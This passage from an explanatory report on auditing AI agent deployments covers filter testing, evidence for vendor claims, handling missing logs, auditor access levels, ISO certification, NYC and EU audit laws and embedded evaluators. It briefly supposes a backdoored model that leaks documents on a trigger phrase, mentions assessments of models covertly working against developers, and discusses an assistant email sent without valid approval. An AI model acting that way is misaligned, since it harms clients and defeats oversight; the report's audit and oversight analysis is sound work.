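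An output filter needs many more tests, on cases that the provider has not used to build or adjust it. Suppose the auditor collects 400 recent emails that two lawyers consider harmless, and 60 others in which the lawyers have planted confidential facts. The filter misses 3 of the 60 and holds 20 of the 400, so both error rates are 5% in the test. With 95% confidence, the auditor can say only that the miss rate is below about 12% and the false-alarm rate below about 7%. The firm needs a miss rate of 5% or less to meet its tolerance of one bad email in 1,000, and this test could have established that only if the filter had caught all 60.

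Planted violations can also be too easy to spot. If the lawyers write all 60 in the same style, the filter may catch them by their style and miss real disclosures that read differently. Dai and colleagues faced this problem when they altered agents' records for their experiment. They put the program that made the alterations through five rounds of repairs, and used the altered records only once a strong model, shown each original beside its altered copy, could not identify the copies more often than chance.

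The auditor then makes components fail. If the filter's model stops responding, the software should hold each email, but badly written software may treat the lack of a response as approval and send it. The auditor can also fill the log's storage, or restart the gate and check that it loads today's payee list and not an old copy.

These tests show how the wrapper works on the day of the audit. For a claim about March, the auditor also needs the record of changes to the wrapper's settings. If someone switched the filter off from 10 to 12 March, the tests provide no evidence about emails from those three days.

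### Six claims that vendors make

Zhao and colleagues list the least evidence that would settle each of six common claims, and what would remain unknown even then.

| Claim | Minimum evidence | What it cannot show |
|---|---|---|
| "The deployed agent is the one we documented." | The run records identify the same versions of the model, tool definitions and controls as those in force | That documentation of the model covers the system's controls |
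| "Every external action is logged." | The log gives the details of each action, such as the recipient, and matches in both directions an independent record that every such action must reach | That no action bypassed every recorded path |
| "A person approves every external transmission." | The authorization server holds a grant that a user approved, that was valid at the time, and that covers the action and its details | What the approver understood; who is legally responsible |
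| "The agent follows policy P." | The policy version in force, checked against the evidence for the two claims above | Whether the agent followed semantic rules |
| "Our logs are complete and tamper-proof." | Signatures and hash chains agree with keys and a checkpoint that another party holds; a record that the agent does not write confirms completeness | That the log is tamper-proof; events that no second record covers |
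| "Our evaluation shows the agent catches over-privilege" (unnecessary permissions). | The vendor names what it evaluated and the tool version, compares each data source with a trivial baseline, and provides a repeatable run | Whether the result holds for a new deployment or data source |

No auditor could support the fifth claim as worded, because these checks can reveal tampering but cannot show that it is impossible. A buyer should ask the vendor to drop "tamper-proof" and name the record that the agent does not write. It should also ask whether its own auditor can obtain each record, since the auditor cannot check a claim against a log that the vendor refuses to release.

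### Writing the report

In the March case, the auditor reports that the email of 6 March contradicts the claim and that two other emails are undecidable. When evidence is missing and the auditor also knows of a material error, ISAE 3000 similarly requires the auditor to describe both. The report must identify the criteria, the level of assurance and any significant inherent limitations, summarise the work, and keep the conclusion separate from any recommendations.

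Zhao and colleagues' recommendations for the March case include having the gateway record which program sent an email and giving another party a checkpoint of the agent's log. They also suggest that the gateway check for a grant before it delivers an email. This would make the gateway an action gate, which could have stopped the email of 6 March.

The three verdicts are not formal assurance opinions. If missing evidence could have a material effect, an auditor working under ISAE 3000 gives a qualified conclusion, worded as "except for" the problem, or declines to give any conclusion. With limited assurance, even an auditor who reaches a favourable conclusion states only that nothing came to their attention to suggest a material error. A buyer would overstate that conclusion by repeating it as "the auditor confirmed that a person approves every email".

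*Record Sufficiency* (Brandes, 2026) discusses this kind of misreading in decision records generally. For example, people may take "released" as permission to use an image for any purpose. Brandes argues that a record should state what the decision does not establish, what it depends on, and where someone can challenge it.

A record may follow a template and still not answer these questions. Brandes made 164 faulty variants of three invented records and checked them with a schema, a program-readable list of required fields. The schema rejected all 51 variants that lacked a required section and accepted the other 113, which had faults such as empty answers or a rule that cited unlisted evidence. Brandes designed both the schema and the faults, so the result illustrates the problem but does not measure how often it occurs. A person has to check that the limitations section of an audit report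 contains something specific about that audit.

### What stays out of reach

The user in the second state approved the grant four seconds before delivery. The grant does not show what the user understood, nor would a record of which documents they had opened.

The auditor cannot check a semantic rule by matching records either, but can have lawyers read a sample of emails and estimate how often the approved ones disclose a secret. This error rate depends on the lawyers' judgement, so the report should present it separately from the verdict on P-7.

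The audit's verdict also does not settle legal responsibility. The email of 6 March broke the firm's policy, but it may have been lawful if the client wanted the press to have the document. An email sent under a fully valid grant may still breach a court order. Even when the policy matches the law, the verdict does not determine whether the user, the firm or the provider must pay for the damage.

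### When the records are silent

Zhao and colleagues ask who should bear the uncertainty when a record does not show what happened, but do not answer. An operator that fears an audit benefits from losing its logs if gaps always count in its favour. But if gaps always count as violations, the auditor will sometimes accuse people of something they did not do. In the fourth state, for example, the user may have properly approved the email an hour before the log disappeared.

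A better solution is to leave the verdict at "undecidable" and attach a consequence to the missing record. "Keep a grant record for every external email" is a structural rule, and the auditor can establish that the firm broke it without knowing whether the grant existed. The operator should usually bear this consequence because it chose the logging software and could have kept a second copy, while the client whose document went astray could have done neither.

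The consequence of missing evidence should depend on why it is missing. ISAE 3000 lists several reasons why expected evidence may be unavailable, including a company's retention policy, poor information systems and restrictions that the audited party imposes. A firm that deletes logs after the legally required six months should be treated differently from one that deletes them during a dispute. Similarly, under Rule 37(e) of the US Federal Rules of Civil Procedure, a judge may presume that lost electronic records were unfavourable to a party only if that party intended to deprive the other side of them.

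A regulator or buyer can settle much of this in advance. The firm's approval could require, for instance, that if more than one external email in 1,000 is undecidable in any month, the assistant may only draft emails until the firm repairs the log. The firm would then bear the consequences of the gap without anyone having to claim that the missing approvals never existed. The contract with the provider should specify who pays if the provider's software lost the records.

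## Who audits, with what access, and what audit laws have produced

To settle the March claim, an auditor must get records from three teams, and a buyer will trust the verdict only if the auditor had no reason to prefer one answer. Both conditions depend on who employs the auditor, who pays, and what a contract or law lets the auditor see.

### Five kinds of auditor

These are the usual arrangements, though they vary by contract and country:

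| Auditor | Who pays | Who sees the result |
|---|---|---|
| Internal reviewer, such as the firm's risk staff | The audited company | Its managers and board |
| Hired external auditor, such as an accounting firm | Usually the audited company | The client, and anyone else the contract or law names |
| Notified body, a private certifier that an EU country has designated | The provider | The provider and the authorities |
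| Government evaluator | Taxpayers | The government and the company; sometimes the public, in summary |
| Embedded evaluator, an outsider who works inside a company for weeks or months | Varies | The company, then the public after any redactions |

Internal reviewers usually have the most access. Professional standards expect them to have unrestricted access to data, systems and staff, as *How frontier AI companies could implement an internal audit function* explains. But they work for the company they are checking, and buyers rarely read their findings.

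Under Article 43 of the EU AI Act, the provider of a hiring or credit-scoring system assesses its own compliance. Notified bodies, which are independent assessors, mainly assess biometric systems and AI in products such as medical devices. The CE marking on a hiring tool declares that the tool meets EU requirements, but it does not show that an outsider tested it.

Governments also evaluate models before release, as the UK's AI Security Institute and its American counterpart, CAISI, have done. Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues (2026), in *Frontier AI Auditing*, doubt that governments can do most of this work, because governments struggle to hire enough specialists and keep up with new models. They propose that private auditors do the audits while public authorities set the rules and punish negligence. British law already has a mixed arrangement for online platforms. According to *Law and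 the Emerging Political Economy of Algorithmic Audits* (2024), the regulator Ofcom can commission a "skilled person's report" itself, or have the platform commission one with Ofcom's approval.

### How much an auditor can see

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell et al., 2024) distinguishes several levels of access. With black-box access, an auditor can only send inputs to a system and read its outputs. With white-box access, the auditor can also inspect the model's parameters and internal calculations, and retrain it. Grey-box access falls between the two. "Outside-the-box" access covers other material, such as source code, training data, documentation and the company's own test results.

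They give four reasons why queries alone are insufficient. The first is that there are far too many possible inputs to test them all. Suppose someone has tampered with the training data so that the assistant's model leaks a document whenever an email contains a certain odd phrase. A tester who doesn't know the phrase will probably never type it. With white-box access, the tester can calculate how small changes to an input affect the output and use this to search for dangerous inputs. Retraining the model can also reveal abilities it normally does not show.

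Queries also don't show which component did what. If the assistant fails to send a confidential draft, a tester can't tell whether the model declined to write it or an output filter stopped it, which matters to a firm that plans to change the filter.

Their third reason is that results depend on which inputs the tester chose, and a company that knows the tests can adjust the system to pass them without fixing the fault. Finally, explanations of a system's decisions are often unreliable when they rely only on its outputs.

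*From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) defends black-box access as the minimum for an audit, because such access shows how the actual system behaves on new cases and carries less risk than stronger access. Casper and colleagues mostly agree, since they also consider queries useful. The access an audit needs depends on the claim being checked. An auditor checking the firm's payee limit needs a test account, the gate's code and the bank's records, and would learn nothing more from the model's parameters. Checking a provider's claim that its model has no hidden tendency to deceive would require looking inside the model.

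Companies have reasons to limit access. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) says that some safety information could help malicious actors, and that details of training and computing power are commercially sensitive. Anthropic also withholds its models' architecture because evaluators may work for competitors too, according to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*. But information that a company considers a trade secret can also be essential for judging a risk, a source told Reuters. Casper and colleagues suggest letting auditors test a model without being able to copy it, or having them work in a secure room under a confidentiality agreement.

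Brundage and colleagues propose four "AI Assurance Levels" that would tell readers how much auditors had to take on trust. They recommend level 1 for all developers of the most capable ("frontier") models, and describe it as the best of current practice. They recommend that the leading companies soon move to level 2, where auditors see more non-public information, rely less on the company's statements and examine the whole organisation. At level 4, auditors could rule out significant deception by the company, but nobody can yet carry out an audit at level 3 or 4.

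Their proposal also gives each finding an expiry condition. In December 2025 most outside evaluators had only black-box access, and assessments were typically one-off.

### What an ISO certificate shows

A provider may answer a request for an audit with a certificate under ISO/IEC 42001, the 2023 standard for AI management systems. To earn one, an organisation needs an AI policy, named responsibilities, risk and impact assessments, internal audits, management reviews and a process for correcting faults. The certificate is evidence that this management system exists and that a certifier has checked it.

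The standard sets no maximum error rate for any AI system. The firm could hold a certificate while its assistant sent 40 bad emails a month, so long as it assessed the risk and followed its own procedures for handling it. The firm also chooses which activities the certificate covers, and can exclude some of the listed controls if it gives reasons. A buyer should therefore ask for the scope of the certificate and the "statement of applicability", which lists the controls and the exclusions. If neither covers the assistant, the buyer can learn nothing useful about it from the certificate.

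ISO/IEC 42006, published in 2025, adds AI requirements to the general rules for bodies that certify management systems, including what the audit team must know about AI and how to calculate the length of an audit. The general rules forbid a certifier from advising a client on the management system it will certify. There is more reason to trust a certificate if the certifier meets these requirements.

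### Hiring audits in New York City

New York City's Local Law 144, which the city began to enforce in July 2023, applies to employers that use automated tools for hiring or promotion. It requires a yearly bias audit by an independent auditor, publication of the results, and a notice to applicants.

The auditor calculates an "impact ratio" for each race and gender category, which is the category's selection rate divided by the highest rate. If a tool recommends 30% of men and 21% of women, the ratio for women is 0.7. The law sets no minimum ratio, so an employer can publish that figure and keep using the tool. The audit also doesn't cover age or disability, or whether the tool picks good workers.

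For *Null Compliance* (2024), 155 students checked 391 employers and found only 18 audit reports (4.6%) and 13 notices (3.3%). Some of the other employers may have used no tool that required an audit, and *Auditing the Use of Language Models to Guide Hiring Decisions* (2024) points out that employers have "unfettered discretion" to decide whether the law covers them. An outsider who finds no report therefore cannot tell whether an employer needs no audit or is ignoring the law.

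The city's enforcement agency had trouble doing so too. In December 2025 the New York State Comptroller published a review of enforcement from July 2023 to June 2025. The Comptroller called enforcement "ineffective" and criticised inaccurate compliance reviews and the handling of complaints, according to DLA Piper's *Critical audit of NYC's AI hiring law signals increased risk for employers* (2026). The compliance guide *NYC Local Law 144 Explained* (2026) reports that the agency found one possible violation among 32 companies, while the Comptroller's staff found 17. The Comptroller made 13 recommendations. The city has promised improvements, according to the title of DCI Consulting's *NY State Audits Local Law 144 Enforcement, NYC Promises Improvements*.

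A similar rule could require every employer above a certain size to file a statement, including those that use no automated tool. A missing statement would then be a violation, which an agency could find by comparing the list of employers required to file with the list of those that did. The agency would still have to investigate some employers that say they use no tool.

### Audits of large online platforms

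The EU's Digital Services Act requires very large online platforms and search engines to pay for an independent audit at least once a year. The auditor must reach reasonable assurance about whether the platform complies with its obligations. According to *Auditing Recommender Systems* (2023), the report must give an opinion of "positive", "positive with comments" or "negative", and any opinion other than "positive" must come with recommendations and a timetable. These reports are public, apart from confidential passages, so outsiders can examine how the auditors worked.

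Under draft EU rules, auditors were to consider three risks, according to *Addressing the regulatory gap* (2024). Inherent risk is the chance that the activity itself leads to a breach, control risk is the chance that the platform's controls miss it, and detection risk is the chance that the auditor misses it. If those chances were 20%, 25% and 20%, the chance of an undetected breach would be their product, 1%. Multiplying them works only if the platform's and the auditor's misses are independent, which is doubtful if the auditor relies on the platform's own data.

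*Beyond the Checkbox* (2026) examined three reports from the first round of audits, EY's on Facebook and Instagram and KPMG's on TikTok. It looked at provisions including the ban on targeting advertisements with sensitive personal data and the user's right to a feed that does not rely on profiling. The paper argues for "algorithmic auditing" to strengthen these checks. For the feed, an auditor could confirm that the settings page has the right button, but that would not show whether the button works. To test that, the auditor could create accounts with different histories, press the button and compare what appears.

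Three reports are a small basis for judging the whole regime. *Beyond the Checkbox* describes them as all the published first-round reports from major social media platforms, but *Doing Audits Right?* (2025), a paper on sampling and the legal analysis of content, also cites audits of YouTube, Snapchat and Pinterest. A random sample of posts can easily miss rare violations, just as a sample of the firm's emails can.

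### Evaluators inside AI companies

Until recently, outsiders often tested only the finished model, shortly before its release. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that such tests could not have caught the Hugging Face incident, which arose much earlier in development. Apollo, which evaluates AI models and sells monitoring software, adds that many risks depend on a company's procedures as much as on its model. Its *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) proposes that evaluators verify or disprove specific safety claims and report publicly. Apollo has an interest in the idea because it wanted to become an embedded evaluator.

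METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI, had already tried a lighter version. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*, Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR access to their most capable internal models, including the models' unedited reasoning. METR stated that, except where the report noted otherwise, the companies had redacted nothing important to its conclusions. Without such a statement, readers could mistake a report with its worst finding removed for a clean one.

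On 12 September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, pledged to bring in embedded evaluators, and OpenAI's Sam Altman also promised employee-level access. Anthropic began in October with six METR staff, who have company computers, office space and roughly the same access as its own risk teams. Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push* reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture remain off limits. Anthropic can't veto METR's findings but can require narrow redactions, which METR may dispute in public without revealing the redacted text. Other evaluators have less freedom. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit, is on the lowest of three tiers and needs Anthropic's approval to publish.

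OpenAI announced four pilots on 16 November in *Our first phase of embedded assessments*. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, Apollo will assess whether models could covertly work against their developers, and METR will study alignment and monitoring during OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run. Goodfire, which studies how models work internally, will work primarily for OpenAI's own researchers. The research lab Transluce will spend six weeks on site reviewing OpenAI's internal alignment tests, according to its *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*.

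These terms are narrower than the September promise. OpenAI can withhold information from Apollo for reasons of technical infeasibility, security or intellectual property, and it selects the staff Apollo may speak with, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI. A critic complains that no assessor can read the company's internal messages, according to Head Topics' *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough*, a repost of an NPR report. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to other staff and that no standards for embedded evaluation exist yet. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomes the choice of assessors but concludes that the programme does not meet Altman's commitment.

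Evaluators also need enough time to use their access. Two METR staff and another researcher spent six days at OpenAI investigating the Hugging Face incident. Mother Jones reports that they had so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, whose output often missed key details or was wrong. Rules that require an embedded evaluator should therefore set a minimum number of working days as well as list the systems the evaluator can access.

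### Which measures reach a deployment

Most of the new measures apply to the companies that develop advanced models, and would leave the firm's assistant unaudited. This was the position in December 2026:

| Measure | What it provides for | Status | Whom it reaches |
|---|---|---|---|
| Local Law 144 | Yearly bias audit, published results, notice to applicants | In force | Employers that use hiring tools |
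| Digital Services Act | Yearly audit of compliance | In force | Very large platforms and search engines |
| Illinois SB 315 | Yearly independent audit | Audits from 2028; check whether enacted | Large frontier developers |
| California SB 813 | Private bodies that certify AI, as introduced | Check whether enacted | Mainly developers |
| California AB 1405 | Registration of AI auditors | Check whether enacted | Auditors doing audits that state law requires |
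| White House Accord | Independent external auditors or evaluators | Signed 29 September; voluntary | Six technology companies |
| Anthropic's pledge | Embedded evaluators | METR on site since October | One developer |
| OpenAI's pledge | Embedded evaluators | Four pilots announced in November | One developer |

As introduced in 2025, SB 813 would have given certified developers some protection against injury lawsuits in exchange for submitting to outside checks. AB 1405 would give people a way to report misconduct by registered auditors. It is unclear whether either bill became law before California's two-year legislative session ended in November 2026. If not, supporters must reintroduce it. The status of SB 315 is also unclear, but even if it is law, it does not require any developer to be audited until 2028.

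The six signatories of the White House Accord are Anthropic, OpenAI, Google, Meta, Nvidia and xAI, according to UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*. OpenAI says its pilots support its commitments under the Accord. A company could legally abandon such a pilot, although doing so would break its commitment.

An audit of a developer can still help the firm indirectly. If METR found that a model often ignores its instructions, the firm would have good reason to tighten its own controls. But METR would not check the firm's payee list, mail gateway or approvals. The firm or its customers have to arrange an audit of those themselves, by contract if no law requires it.

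### Problems with auditors, and what might fix them

An auditor paid by the company it audits has a reason to be lenient. Brundage and colleagues cite Enron and Wirecard as examples of what can happen when auditors depend on a few large clients. They recommend disclosure of financial ties, standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a friendly auditor, waiting periods for people moving between auditors and AI companies, and other ways of paying auditors. The Digital Services Act already bars an auditor that sold the platform related services in the previous year, and it caps any auditor's tenure at ten consecutive years.

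The best evidence for changing who pays auditors comes from pollution control. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan, 2013) reports an experiment with 473 factories in Gujarat, India, where factories chose and paid their own environmental auditors. For about half of the factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them from a central pool and had others recheck some of their readings. These auditors were about 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories they audited then polluted less. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. A chimney reading is also easier to recheck than a judgment about an AI company's safety practices, though the result should apply better to structural claims such as the March claim.

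Embedded evaluators may grow too friendly with the people they work beside. Anthropic compares them to the examiners that regulators station inside large banks, though it says the comparison is imperfect. Banking has the same problem. Sanneh (2026), in *FDIC should rotate bank examiners to prevent 'capture'*, reports that the US Government Accountability Office has repeatedly raised concerns that the FDIC does not require its case managers to rotate. AI companies could rotate evaluators, but each newcomer would need time to learn the systems, and few people have the skills.

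That shortage is already visible, with METR working at both Anthropic and OpenAI. Clubic reports that even METR researchers on other projects with Anthropic cannot see the embedded team's work. Brundage and colleagues propose accrediting auditors and letting small specialist organisations form teams. *Addressing the regulatory gap* proposes including civil society groups. Neither paper's remedy has a track record in frontier AI. Automating the analysis is another option, but the experience at OpenAI suggests that someone has to check the agents' output.

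Audits can also become document collection. Brundage and colleagues propose letting auditors choose their own tests instead of confirming the company's, and creating a body to audit the auditors, modelled on the one that oversees American accounting firms. In New York, the Comptroller's staff found 17 possible violations where the first reviewers had found one, which is some evidence that rechecking works. A regulator could repeat a random 5% of audits each year and publish how often the second auditor disagreed with the first.

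Cost may be the main obstacle for a small deployer. Reading 300 of the assistant's emails at two minutes each takes about ten hours, and testing the gate and matching the logs take more time. The firm can limit the cost by auditing one or two claims a year, starting with those whose failure would harm it most. Customers of the same provider can also split the cost of auditing the parts they share, such as the gate's code, so that each customer separately checks only its own payee list, permissions and records.

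Under the city's rules for Local Law 144, an employer can in some cases rely on an audit that uses other employers' data. Sharing audits saves money, but a tool that treats applicants fairly across 50 companies may treat them unfairly at the 51st. A shared audit of the assistant would have the same weakness if one customer had switched off the address check.
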